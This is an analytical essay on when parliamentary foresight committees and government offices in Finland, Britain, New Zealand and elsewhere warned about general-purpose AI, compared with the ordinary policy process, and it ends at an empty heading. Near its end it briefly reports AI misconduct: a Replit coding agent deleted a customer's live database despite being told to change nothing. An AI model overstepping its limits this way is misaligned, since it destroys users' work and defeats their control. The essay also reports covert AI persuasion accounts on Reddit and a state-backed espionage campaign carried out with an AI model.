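General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models. Two events could mark its arrival. In June 2020 OpenAI gave selected users access to GPT-3, a language model that it described as general-purpose. Höne notes in *GPT-3 for diplomacy?* that the company invited people to try it on virtually any task in English. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. By a common estimate, it had 100 million users about two months later.

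Requiring a warning to predate GPT-3 is the stricter test, because from June 2020 any official who followed the field could see what such models did. Requiring it only to predate ChatGPT is more practical, since a government warned in 2021 still had time to prepare before the public began using chatbots.

Three kinds of warning need separate dates, because an office could be early with one and late with another. Officials had warned about AI in general for years, mostly about biased decisions and lost jobs. A warning about general-purpose models has to concern the harm from systems that can write, talk or program on almost any subject. A warning about severe or hard-to-control harm concerns catastrophes, or systems that people can no longer direct.

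### Finland's committee questions GPT-3

The Finnish committee became interested in GPT-3 while preparing a statement on foreign and security policy, when some of its expert witnesses raised the model as a threat. It then asked Risto Linturi, co-author of its technology rankings, to arrange a demonstration. An introductory paper on the website of the Parliament of Finland (2021) is dated 7 April and the press release about the meeting 9 April, so the hearing took place on 7, 8 or 9 April. In the release, Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee* (2021), the committee claims that it was probably the first parliamentary committee in the world to hear an AI.

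Linturi (2021) explained the method and printed the transcripts in *Tekoälyn nykytila ja sovellukset, pääpaino tekstiä tuottavassa ja dialogisessa tekoälyssä*. GPT-3 could only continue a text, one word at a time. To have it answer questions as a witness, Linturi and the committee's permanent expert, Maria Höyssä, wrote a short description of a character and a sample of the character's speech. A program called Project December sent GPT-3 the description, the committee's question and an empty line for the reply. GPT-3 filled in the line, and the program sent the whole conversation back with the next question.

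They created two characters. "Muskie" was a technology entrepreneur modeled on Elon Musk, and "Saara" was an environmental expert modeled on Greta Thunberg. Members of parliament asked questions aloud or in a chat window, and the experts typed them in on a shared screen.

The questions were mostly about poverty, because the committee was also preparing a report on the United Nations' sustainable development goals. Members asked what the world's most serious problem was, whether Finland's rising welfare costs had a structural cause, how to reduce rural poverty, and whether technology could help the long-term unemployed. Other questions, which members had sent in beforehand, covered climate change, mental health and the birth rate. At the end, members asked both characters about their weekend plans to test the limits of the personalities. The transcripts contain no question about the dangers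 of AI, though members discussed AI among themselves as both an opportunity and a threat.

Some of the answers were wrong. In a practice session, GPT-3 wrote as Saara that renovating buildings to save energy could create more than 500,000 Finnish jobs, "nearly half of the workforce". Finland's workforce is about 2.7 million, and 500,000 is less than a fifth of that. As Muskie, it wrote that a kilogram of lettuce had the same nutrients as 3.5 kilograms of meat. Linturi concluded that users had to check anything the model produced. He presented this as advice for users rather than as a danger to society. Fluent but false answers later became one of the best-known problems with chatbots.

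Linturi was more impressed by how much the two characters differed, even though the same model wrote for both. He thought describing a character might be one way to correct for biased training data. But a system that argues for whatever outlook its user describes is just as useful to a propagandist, who could run thousands of such characters at once.

### What the Finnish experts warned about

Linturi's report of 11 April 2021 contained several warnings specific enough to check. He wrote that applications built on GPT-3 were producing almost five billion words a day, or roughly 100 million newspaper articles a month. If the model's successors were producing ten billion articles a day by the late 2020s, he wrote, the mass media would be dead, and social media would be finished too because most of the participants would be artificial. Ten billion articles a day would be about 3,000 times the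 output he reported for GPT-3. He also expected AI to make complaints to public authorities so easy to write, and so well supported by laws and precedents, that officials would not have time to read them.

These are good warnings, and they include an approximate date. But Linturi also wrote that AI was still suited only to narrow tasks, even though the report included one model's output on poverty, climate policy and mental health. He recommended that Finland boldly exploit AI's easy benefits, and thought people could deal with the risks only as their understanding grew.

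The Committee for the Future adopted two statements on 5 May. The first, *Valtioneuvoston ulko- ja turvallisuuspoliittinen selonteko* (2021), responded to a government report from October 2020. The committee's experts thought the government had covered foreign interference well but should have given more weight to defending against false information. GPT-3 was one of their examples. They said AI was not far from holding millions of simultaneous conversations on social media, and that fake videos could influence elections or ruin a company's reputation. One expert thought this could destroy social media in its present form, and the statement named strong identity checks as a countermeasure.

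In its formal conclusions, the committee asked for closer analysis of how AI and social media together could create a new kind of disinformation, but it did not name GPT-3. The same list included autonomous weapons, virtual currencies and food security. The Committee for the Future was more direct in the second statement, on the European Union's foresight work, where it described GPT-3's ability to hold millions of conversations as a threat and said that people would find it harder to recognise a machine. The committee deserves credit for the warning because it made the point in its own words instead of leaving it to a witness.

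However, the main AI proposal in that second statement was an EU programme to use AI for foresight. A committee project with the same two purposes ran from April to December 2021. According to EPTA's *The status and uses of discursive AI*, it covered threats such as deepfakes and fake people on social media, and tested AI as a foresight tool.

### Was the Finnish committee ahead of its ministries?

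Finland's ministries had started working on AI early, but their aim was to make the country a leader in applying it. They launched the Artificial Intelligence Programme in 2017, and in 2018 one of its working groups published a study of AI's effects on employment, skills and ethics.

The committee was working on the same subjects that year. It ranked neural networks first among 100 technologies and commissioned Toni Ahlqvist, a futures researcher, to study the social tensions that such technologies might cause. *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* (Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues, 2022), a book on AI that the committee published, includes a foreword in which members look back on this work. They quote Ahlqvist asking whether people would need a real-time check on whether they were talking to a person, a robot, an avatar or an algorithm. This was a good question to ask two years before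 GPT-3, though it was not a warning. The committee also advised in 2018 that public authorities should not depend on opaque AI systems bought from elsewhere. On AI in general, neither the committee nor the ministries were clearly ahead.

The committee seems to have been first to warn about general-purpose models. The nearest comparable document from the ordinary process is a December 2022 report by Traficom, the transport and communications agency, on AI-enabled cyberattacks, including the impersonation of real people. The committee was about 19 months ahead of that report. This is an upper limit, because an earlier ministry paper would shorten the lead.

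Parliament as a whole did not hold a topical debate on AI until 17 September 2024, more than three years after the committee's statements. In a speech prepared for the debate, *puhe Eduskunnan ajankohtaiskeskusteluun tekoälystä*, Harakka (2024) remarked that it was about time, since ChatGPT had come out almost two years earlier. The committee had tried earlier to draw attention to the subject. In October 2022, about seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Linturi (2022), in *Introduction and remarks on the AI demonstration*, presented a speech written by GPT-3 and delivered by an artificial talking head at a world meeting of parliamentary future committees in Helsinki.

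EU lawmaking slightly weakens Finland's claim to have warned first. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission advised that people had a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. The Commission included the idea in its proposed AI Act on 21 April 2021, ten days after Linturi's report and two weeks before the committee's statements. So ordinary European policymakers had already identified the danger of people mistaking a machine for a person. The Finnish committee added the point about scale, which came from the new models.

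### A European proposal that overlooked general-purpose models

An earlier warning might have changed the Commission's proposal, which sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and placed the heaviest duties on uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. That approach works for a program built to sort job applications, but a model such as GPT-3 has no single intended purpose. Its developer would have escaped most of the duties, while a small company that adapted the model for recruitment could have had to meet them all.

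GPT-3 had been available for ten months when the Commission published its draft. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the EU's Council of ministers, proposed text on general-purpose AI to fill the gap, and negotiators argued over the subject for the next two years. The final law, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for those that pose a "systemic risk".

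Later in 2021 Finland's Committee for the Future issued a statement on the proposed AI Act and four other government papers on digital policy. In the foreword to the AI book, dated 16 February 2022, members summarised and extended their conclusions from that work. They warned that AI might carry out automated interference in public debate, and that a human-like interface could make people imagine a human-like intelligence behind it. They wrote that carelessly designed systems could overrun society until "no one would be in control". But they argued that rules adopted for safety must not prevent people from benefiting from new technology.

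### Britain's two AI papers

The Government Office for Science published a paper on AI on 9 November 2016. It dealt mainly with how government could use machine learning to make decisions, and discussed bias, privacy and accountability. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had discussed much the same issues in a report on robotics and AI on 12 October, which also called for a standing commission on the subject. The four-week gap is weak evidence of who was more alert, because both must have done the work at the same time, but the foresight office, with its professional staff, did not publish earlier than an ordinary committee of MPs.

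Ministers went further in the National AI Strategy of 22 September 2021, writing that they took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Such an AI would match people at most tasks but pursue goals its makers did not intend. Few governments had put anything similar in an official strategy. The warning was vague, since ministers described the consequences only as unforeseeable changes for Britain and the world.

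The government discussed general-purpose models at some length in a March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. In one of its examples, a chatbot recommends a dangerous activity it found on the internet, and a user tries it and is hurt.

The Government Office for Science published its main paper on general-purpose AI only in late October 2023, days before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. The paper set out five scenarios for 2030, ranging from AI that disappoints to AI that is highly capable and hard to predict. The office wrote that the evidence could not rule out an existential threat from badly controlled systems, although many experts thought such a threat very unlikely. The paper was careful and probably useful to the delegates, but the office wrote it to support a summit the prime minister had already called, so it could hardly have alerted him to the issue.

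### New Zealand, Wales and Singapore

In New Zealand, the ordinary policy process addressed the risks of algorithms before the foresight duty existed. On 28 July 2020 the government launched the Algorithm Charter, in which more than 20 public agencies promised to manage bias in their algorithms, protect privacy and keep people responsible for decisions. Parliament's Act requiring long-term briefings received assent nine days later, and the first briefing came about 14 months after the charter. It would be unfair to blame the duty for coming later, but departments had another chance to warn early about general-purpose models, and their known AI warnings concern biased data.

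Officials not involved in the briefings reacted faster to ChatGPT. By July 2023 they had issued guidance for public servants on generative AI, including the risk of entering sensitive information. The national AI strategy followed in July 2025, 31 months after ChatGPT's release, and mainly encouraged businesses to adopt AI under light regulation. The delay might have given a foresight body an opportunity, but none of the departments took it.

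The Welsh record is similar. Both Commissioners wrote about AI in general. The first did so 21 months after the Welsh parliament's economy committee, and the second did so about five months before the committee.

Singapore's regulators moved early. In January 2019 the country's data protection commission published a model framework advising companies that use AI to decide how closely people should supervise a system based on how likely and how severe the possible harm was. In June 2023 the media development authority and the company Aicadium published a paper on generative AI that listed six risks, including confident mistakes, disinformation and the difficulty of giving a model the right values.

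Outsiders cannot tell whether the Centre for Strategic Futures had warned ministers before then. Its published essays discuss AI, but nobody seems to have searched them for the first mention of a specific harm.

### The American one-off duty

The United States has a different kind of legal duty that covers only the worst outcomes. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release. The Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess risks that could seriously set back human civilisation or cause human extinction. Their report was due within a year and had to include experts' estimates of the danger over the next 30 years.

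The department gave the work to the research organisation RAND, which published its assessment on 30 October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. RAND studied six threats: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. Its researchers judged that the risk from the first four was rising. They saw AI as a threat largely because it could make other catastrophes more likely, for example by helping someone create a dangerous disease, and stressed how uncertain any estimate was.

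The duty made officials consider AI alongside older dangers, which would have been harder for a ministry responsible for only one of them, but it did not produce an early warning. Biden had issued an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, exactly a year before RAND's report. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and its definition of such models mentioned biological weapons, cyberattacks and evading human control.

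White House officials had discussed fears of superintelligent AI much earlier, in an October 2016 report on the technology's future, but advised that these fears should have little effect on current policy. An office can therefore identify a danger early and still fail to warn about it. A duty to repeat the exercise every few years would have made officials revisit that judgment, but the 2022 Act required only one report.

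### The dates compared

A positive relative lead again means the foresight body warned first. The table's last column shows how long before ChatGPT's release the foresight body warned, and a minus sign means it warned afterward.

| Country | Foresight body | Ordinary process | Relative lead | Lead time to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI in general** | | | | |
| Britain | Government Office for Science, Nov 2016 | Commons committee, Oct 2016 | −1 month | 73 months |
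| Finland | Committee for the Future, 2018 | AI programme, 2018 | About 0 | About 4 years |
| Wales | Commissioner, May 2020 | Economy committee, Aug 2018 | −21 months | 30 months |
| New Zealand | Briefings, Sept 2021 at the earliest | Algorithm Charter, July 2020 | −14 months at best | 14 months at most |
| Singapore | Unknown | Model framework, Jan 2019 | Unknown | Unknown |
| **General-purpose models** | | | | |
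| Finland | Committee for the Future, May 2021 | Traficom, Dec 2022 | +19 months at most | 19 months |
| Britain | Government Office for Science, Oct 2023 | White paper, March 2023 | −7 months | −11 months |
| Singapore | Unknown | Generative AI paper, June 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |
| New Zealand | No clear warning known | Guidance, July 2023 | None | None |
| **Severe or hard-to-control harm** | | | | |
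| Finland | Committee for the Future, Feb 2022 | No clear warning known | Unknown | 9 months |
| Britain | Government Office for Science, Oct 2023 | National AI Strategy, Sept 2021 | −25 months | −11 months |
| United States | RAND, under the 2022 Act, Oct 2024 | Executive order, Oct 2023 | −12 months | −23 months |

In the eight of these cases where a relative lead can be calculated, the foresight body was ahead in one, about level in one and behind in six. The dates come from the clearest known public documents, so a thorough search of any country's archives could change them, most likely by revealing earlier warnings from the ordinary process.

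### How the answer changes

The Finnish committee was the first body in the table to warn about general-purpose models, but its warning came 11 months after GPT-3. The British white paper came 33 months after GPT-3, and the Government Office for Science's warning came 40 months after. Measured against ChatGPT instead, the committee was 19 months early and the other two were still late.

The order depends on the kind of warning. The British bodies warned first about AI in general, with the committee of MPs just ahead of the foresight office. Finland warned first about general-purpose models. British ministers were first to warn of severe harm if their 2021 sentence about artificial general intelligence counts as a warning, and the Finnish foreword followed five months later, in February 2022. A strict reader could reject the British sentence because it names no definite harm, and might also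 reject the Finnish passage because it seems to be more about badly designed administrative systems than very capable AI. The committee's experts had come close to discussing very capable AI in May 2021, when they said that GPT-3's ability to read programming languages could let AI improve itself. But they attached no harm to this, and the committee left it out of a list of disasters to prepare for that ranged from power cuts to nuclear accidents.

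If neither passage qualifies, the first clear official warnings of severe harm came in 2023, when ordinary policymakers in several countries issued them within a few months of each other. By then, well-known researchers were already saying the same thing in newspapers.

### What researchers had already said

OpenAI described the dangers of GPT-3 in the May 2020 paper that introduced the model. The paper listed disinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent essays and the abuse of legal and government processes. The last resembles Linturi's flood of official complaints, and his report links to the paper. In February 2019, OpenAI had also held back the full version of an earlier model, GPT-2, saying that people might use it to generate misleading news or impersonate others online.

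*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 paper by 26 researchers, had warned even earlier of automated and personally tailored fraud, fake video and political manipulation. The Finnish committee's warning about general-purpose models therefore came about a year after the developers' and three years after the academics'.

The gap is far wider for severe harm. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, and that people would need to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience, and in 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published a list of practical safety problems. Governments could have learned about the risk by reading these works. Officials may have been right to doubt such a distant danger in 1965,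 but the doubt was harder to justify once AI models had begun to improve every year.

The Finnish members noticed a technical warning within a year and passed it to the committee responsible for foreign policy. They did not discover the danger before the people building the technology, but that would be too much to expect of a small parliamentary committee.

### Which of the harms have occurred?

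Several of the harms have occurred, including most of those the Finnish experts described in 2021. In April 2025 it emerged that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had used AI accounts to post more than 1,000 comments in a debating forum on Reddit, without telling the people they were trying to persuade. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls that faked President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in a primary election. Linturi had also mentioned cyber espionage in passing, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

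The predicted flood of official complaints has begun on a smaller scale. By late 2025 a British company was selling AI-written objections to building plans, and planners worried about the extra work. Judges in several countries have dealt with court papers that cite cases invented by AI. The mass media and social networks have not collapsed so far, but Linturi's deadline for that is still a few years away.

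Bias was a problem before general-purpose models and remains one. Researchers still dispute how many jobs AI has eliminated. As for control, AI systems have sometimes acted against their users' instructions. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing. That was far less serious than the catastrophes covered by the American Act, none of which AI had caused by the end of 2026.

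## Which features of a duty help or hinder early warning?

A body is most likely to warn early if it can take up a new subject at any time and knows whom to ask about the technology. A long fixed cycle delays warnings the most. Independence, neutrality and a compulsory reply have less effect on when a warning comes than on how frank it is and whether anyone acts on it. These conclusions are tentative because they rest on a handful of countries, each of which combined several features.

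### Who picks the topic

New Zealand let each department head choose a subject, with guidance from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC). For the second round, DPMC recommended issues that had received too little attention, which helps early warning. But it also advised departments to avoid topics where the government was already developing policy, because the public might confuse the foresight consultation with the policy consultation. The government was working on its AI strategy at the time, so this advice may explain why no department chose AI.

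New Zealand's approach of excluding subjects that officials were already working on should have led to more original subjects, but a ministry can work on a technology for years while thinking mainly about its benefits. A rule that excluded a subject only when officials were already examining its risks might have left AI open. Britain's Foresight programme does nearly the opposite of New Zealand, so each report has a reader but tends to come late.

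DPMC also wanted each topic to be closely connected to the department's own functions, which works badly for a technology that affects every department a little. Sally Washington raised this problem before the first briefing came out, in *Taking care of tomorrow today* (2021), an article for the Australia and New Zealand School of Government. She asked who would cover technologies such as AI, which were "everyone's and no-ones". A group of chief executives would check the briefings for overlaps, but only towards the end of the process, and Washington wondered who would look for gaps.

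The argument for having many departments choose what to examine is that one may notice what the others miss. In a hypothetical example, if 13 departments each had an independent 10% chance of choosing a particular technology, the chance that at least one would choose it would be about 75%, compared with 10% for a single office. New Zealand's departments were not independent in this sense, since they followed the same guidance and consulted much the same public at about the same time.

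### Independence from ministers

Officials who need a minister's approval may leave out dangers that would embarrass the government. González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* distinguishes "insulating devices", which move authority from elected politicians to independent bodies, from "constraining devices", which bind politicians to rules that are hard to break. New Zealand's duty did not constrain ministers, and it gave the officials writing under it little insulation, because the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommended telling ministers the proposed topic under the "no surprises" principle.

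There is little sign that independence makes warnings earlier. Finland's Committee for the Future was the first to warn clearly about general-purpose AI, even though most of its members normally support the government. Independence seems to matter more for public candour, as the Welsh Commissioner's blunt remarks about AI suggest. The main argument against independence is that an independent body can lose touch with the people who would have to act.

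### Compulsory consultation

Public consultation may alert officials to a technology they have missed, but it takes time. In DPMC's timetable for the second round, consultation on topics ran from June to September 2024, but drafting began in August, so dropping that consultation would have saved only about two months.

The bigger drawback of consultation is that a department can't easily change its subject afterwards. The business ministry (MBIE) consulted on a draft about blockchain in May 2022, and by then it could hardly have switched to language models without starting again. Even if its officials had become worried about chatbots that summer, the sensible course would have been to finish the blockchain briefing.

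Consultation may be justified for other reasons, such as giving the public a say and making it harder for officials to choose a comfortable subject. But questioning a few well-informed people is probably a quicker way to find new risks. The Finnish committee heard about GPT-3 this way, from its witnesses on foreign policy.

### Political neutrality

New Zealand's chief executives could set out policy options in their briefings but not indicate a preference, so every party can use the analysis. In a 2021 essay for the McGuinness Institute, Wendy McGuinness, Roger Dennis and David Skilling welcomed the briefings partly because opposition parties do not normally see officials' work. But a cautious author may treat neutrality as a reason to balance every danger with an opportunity.

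A foresight body can warn bluntly about dangers while staying neutral about remedies. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress until 1995, did not recommend specific policies, but it stated plainly where the law left people unprotected.

Neutrality is also hard to prove. In *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the Congressional Research Service describes researcher Richard Sclove's argument that OTA's apparent objectivity was partly misleading because framing a study always requires value judgments. Congress had tried to address this by giving OTA a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. OTA was still accused of bias, though a one-party board would surely have attracted more accusations.

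### Technical staff

Specialists should recognise a new technology sooner than generalists and describe its dangers more precisely. New Zealand's departments had few people trained in foresight. Washington reported that some senior leaders privately admitted their departments were "struggling", and that outside experts feared the work was going to staff with no expertise in it. McGuinness, Dennis and Skilling criticised assigning briefings to junior staff and noted that the oil company Shell had more than thirty experts on its scenario team.

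A body can warn early without a large staff. The Finnish committee has a far smaller staff than the British Government Office for Science, but it warned about language models earlier because it could call on an outside expert, Risto Linturi. However, a small body that depends on one expert tends to miss whatever that expert misses. For example, the Finnish list of 2013, which Linturi co-wrote, left out gene editing.

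### A duty on government to reply

Having to reply to a warning can make ministers consider a danger sooner than they otherwise would, although the reply comes too late to make the warning itself earlier. The reply also creates a dated record of what ministers knew. The people who wrote the warning learn from it which of their points ministers rejected and why, which may improve their next report.

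New Zealand did not require ministers to reply, but parliament responded fairly quickly. MBIE published its briefing in November 2022, its officials appeared before a select committee on 10 February 2023, and the committee tabled its report in the week of 20 March.

Ministers can satisfy a duty to reply without answering what was recommended. The Welsh government's initial reply to the Commissioner did not mention the proposed AI commission. A body that wants its recommendations accepted may also start to recommend what ministers already intend to do. It might help to require ministers to state separately whether they agree that the risk is real and what they will do about it. They could then reject an expensive remedy without having to play down the risk.

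### The reporting cycle

MBIE asked the public about the subject of its briefing in July 2021 and published the result about 16 months later. Suppose that departments fix their subjects every three years and always take 16 months to publish. A technology that emerges at a random moment then waits 1.5 years on average for the next choice of subjects:

average delay = 3/2 + 16/12 ≈ 2.8 years

longest delay = 3 + 16/12 ≈ 4.3 years

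The second round came close to the average. DPMC scheduled departments to consider topics in May and June 2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. The first briefings of that round came out in August 2025, so a department that had chosen chatbots at the first opportunity would have published its warning about 33 months after the release.

The calculation assumes that a technology is equally likely to emerge at any point in the cycle, and that officials notice it at once, choose it at the first opportunity and cannot change subjects later. The assumption that they choose it at the first opportunity is generous. If a department had only an even chance of choosing it each time, the average delay would rise by three years to 5.8 years, so choosing the right subjects matters at least as much as choosing subjects often.

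The calculation also treats all departments as choosing at once, which the law did not require. If 12 departments had spread their choices evenly over three years, one would have chosen every three months. But a parliamentary committee wanted every briefing by the same date, to keep them away from elections, so DPMC set a common timetable. Most departments missed the date in the first round.

A government could shorten the delay by choosing subjects more often or by writing faster:

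| Time between choices | Time to publish | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16 months | 34 months | 52 months |
| 3 years | 6 months | 24 months | 42 months |
| 1 year | 16 months | 22 months | 28 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |

A body can also work outside its cycle, as the Finnish committee did with GPT-3 in 2021. If it had waited for the government's next future report, it might have missed ChatGPT's release as well.

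A fixed cycle does at least make officials look ahead when urgent work would otherwise push the task aside. The best arrangement is probably a regular report plus permission, or even an obligation, to publish a short warning whenever something important changes.

### An expert office and a privacy law

OTA had almost everything that New Zealand's departments lacked. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 gave it the basic job of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Congress allowed it 143 staff from 1985, and it also hired many contractors. It produced about 750 assessments, papers and other documents in just over two decades.

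Congress controlled which subjects the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied. OTA could begin a study only if a committee chair or its own board requested it, or if its director decided on one after consulting the board. This gave its reports readers who could write laws, but it also meant that some member of Congress usually had to be interested in a subject before OTA could study it.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Federal Government Information Technology* (1985), a report on electronic surveillance, shows how features of a duty can both help and hinder early warning. A House judiciary subcommittee and a Senate committee requested it. OTA held a workshop with police officials, lawyers and academics, and asked federal agencies about the surveillance technology they used. Of the 142 agency units that replied, 35 used or planned to use such technology, and six of them listed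 monitoring or intercepting electronic mail.

OTA identified five points where someone could intercept an e-mail: on the sender's computer, in transit, in the recipient's mailbox, when printed, and in the e-mail company's stored copies. The law offered little or no protection at most of them. The main statute, from 1968, covered only communications that a person could overhear, so it protected a telephone conversation but not a message sent as data.

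OTA's warning was clear, but Congress was already working on the problem. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), the law began when Senator Patrick Leahy asked the Attorney General in 1984 whether the wiretap law covered e-mail. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing that September. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (P.L. 99-508)* lists a first House bill on 1 October 1984 and two more bills on 19 September 1985. OTA published in October 1985, about 13 months after the hearing.

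That figure may be a little unfair. OTA also gave members of Congress briefings and working papers, so some of its findings could have reached them before publication. The chairman of the House subcommittee that asked for the study also introduced a bill, which makes it hard to separate OTA's influence from that of the ordinary legislative process.

It is easier to show that OTA influenced the Act than that it raised the problem first. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted OTA's finding that legal protections for e-mail were "weak, ambiguous, or non-existent". Congress passed the Act in October 1986 and extended protection to e-mail and data, as OTA had suggested. OTA had also proposed treating all telephone calls alike, but the House bill printed in the Congressional Record (1986) left out the radio link between a cordless telephone and its base, and Congress closed that gap only in 1994.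 The Act also did not create the data protection board that OTA had listed as an option. OTA probably improved a law that Congress would have passed anyway. Even that was unusual, since The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* credits OTA's reports with a clear impact only "occasionally".

OTA was much further ahead on location tracking, which few people were discussing. Mobile phone companies could already tell roughly where a caller was, and OTA predicted that they would be able to track people more precisely as mobile phones became popular and each mast covered a smaller area. It suggested requiring investigators to get a court order for such records, but the 1986 Act set no clear standard for them. In June 2018, almost 33 years after the report, the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's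 past locations from a phone company.

So OTA was late on the question Congress had asked but very early on one its own analysts found during the work. That is a good argument for employing expert staff and giving them time to study a subject properly. But the time OTA took was also its best-known weakness. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University said its reports could take 18 months or more, and both supporters and critics complained that some came out after Congress had made its decisions.

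### Chile protects brain activity

Chile's Senate has a committee on future challenges, science and technology, which Guido Girardi, a doctor, led for years. The committee worked with Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University. In November 2017 Yuste and other researchers had called for new protections against the misuse of devices that record or alter brain activity. Girardi and other committee members proposed a constitutional amendment in October 2020, which became law a year later. The amendment requires the law to protect "brain activity, as well as the information derived from it".

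This was arguably foresight, because a harm soon came before a court. Girardi bought a headset that records electrical signals from the brain and sued its American maker, Emotiv, over its handling of his data. In August 2023, about 22 months after the amendment, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete the data and the authorities to examine the device. Colorado and California added brain data to their privacy laws in 2024. Chile's legislature also acted before most of the country's citizens had heard of the technology, which few legislatures have done.

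Critics reply that the amendment was premature. In 2021 consumer headsets could detect little more than rough signs of attention or drowsiness, and implants that could decode words were being tested on only a few patients. The constitution already protected mental integrity and, since 2018, personal data. The court relied on those protections too, so it might have reached the same result without the amendment. A companion bill to define the terms had not passed when the court ruled. The medical ethicist Joseph Fins warned in 2022 that such reforms could have unintended consequences, including for people with brain injuries who might benefit from the technology.

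The critics have the better argument about the remedy, because mistakes in a constitution are hard to correct and the American states managed with ordinary law. But their objections do not show that the warning was wrong. Committee members took up a specific danger that researchers had described about three years earlier, and acted before the products were common. They could act quickly because they could introduce a bill themselves, without waiting for anyone to reply. However, the same politician promoted the idea, sponsored the amendment and brought the test case, so the lawsuit is weaker evidence of a widespread problem than a complaint from someone uninvolved would have been.

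### Why Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in November 1994 and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a budget of about $21 million and was small enough to close quickly. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, praised OTA's work but said that other agencies duplicated it. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* notes that critics had raised very similar objections when Congress was first considering OTA.

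Later accounts give less weight to the savings. The Harvard Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) calls them "largely symbolic", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* considers symbolism by far the main reason for closing the office. Some members of Congress tried to save part of the office by moving its work to the Congressional Research Service with about a third less money, but the plan did not become law.

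Unwelcome warnings played some part in OTA's closure. In 1984 an OTA study cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of political bias, and in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, so the doubts were reasonable. But Congress kept OTA for eleven years after the study, and several Republicans defended it in 1995. The dispute probably left OTA with fewer supporters when Republicans wanted something to cut.

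### Why Israel's commission lasted five years

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations by law in March 2001. The law, translated in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations*, gave the post unusually strong powers. The Commissioner could comment on any bill that might affect future generations, attend committees, and demand information from public bodies unless a minister objected on grounds such as security. The subjects listed in the law included technology. Committees had to discuss the Commissioner's reports, and the whole Knesset had to debate an annual report.

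Committee chairs also had to give the Commissioner reasonable time to prepare an opinion, which in effect let the Commissioner delay bills. The only person to hold the post, Shlomo Shoham, rarely used this power because doing so would have antagonised all sides. When he did, he worked behind the scenes.

The Knesset did not replace Shoham when his term ended in 2006. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), citing the Knesset's own research centre, attributes this to the cost and to members' feeling that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that it had gone beyond presenting facts to judging "morally what is good and what is bad". Shoham's published priorities were mostly the environment, planning and pensions, and his main work on technology was support for a national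 research council. The commission's power over legislators therefore contributed to its closure, but there is no sign that a warning about technology did.

### Does a law protect the messenger?

| Body | Legal basis | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Statute | 1972–1995 | Congress stopped the money |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Statute | 2001–2006 | Knesset made no new appointment |
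| New Zealand's departmental briefings | Statute | 2020–2026 | Parliament changed the Act |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Statute | Since 2016 | Continues |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Parliament's rules | Since 1993 | Continues |
| UK Foresight programme | None | Since 1994 | Continues |
| Britain's joint scanning programme | None | From 2013 | Government ended it |
| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | None | Since 2009 | Continues |

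Three of the four bodies or duties created by statute ended, compared with one of the four created without a statute. Eight cases are too few to show that statutes are harmful, and governments may legislate where support is already weak. But a statute is clearly not enough to ensure survival. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so OTA is still authorized by law. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget included no money for it.

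Meanwhile, Congress built up technology assessment at the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, without giving the agency specific legal authority for it. The agency produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then created a science and technology office that it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. Funding has proved more useful to technology assessors than a statutory mandate.

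A law does make the end of a foresight programme more public. New Zealand's departmental briefings, for example, ended more publicly than Britain's joint scanning programme. The Finnish committee has probably lasted because it belongs to the members of parliament who would have to abolish it, and because it cannot hold up anyone else's bills.

McGuinness, Dennis and Skilling quote a dilemma described by Margaret Hunn, who helped run the secretariat of New Zealand's Commission for the Future (1976 to 1982). A government can ignore a privately funded institute that publishes unpopular findings, and it can close a public one. Hunn thought public opinion might be the best protection. If she was right about the risk of closure, some bodies still running today may have lasted by saying little that ministers disliked, so a body's long life is poor evidence that it gave good warnings.

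### Proposed reforms

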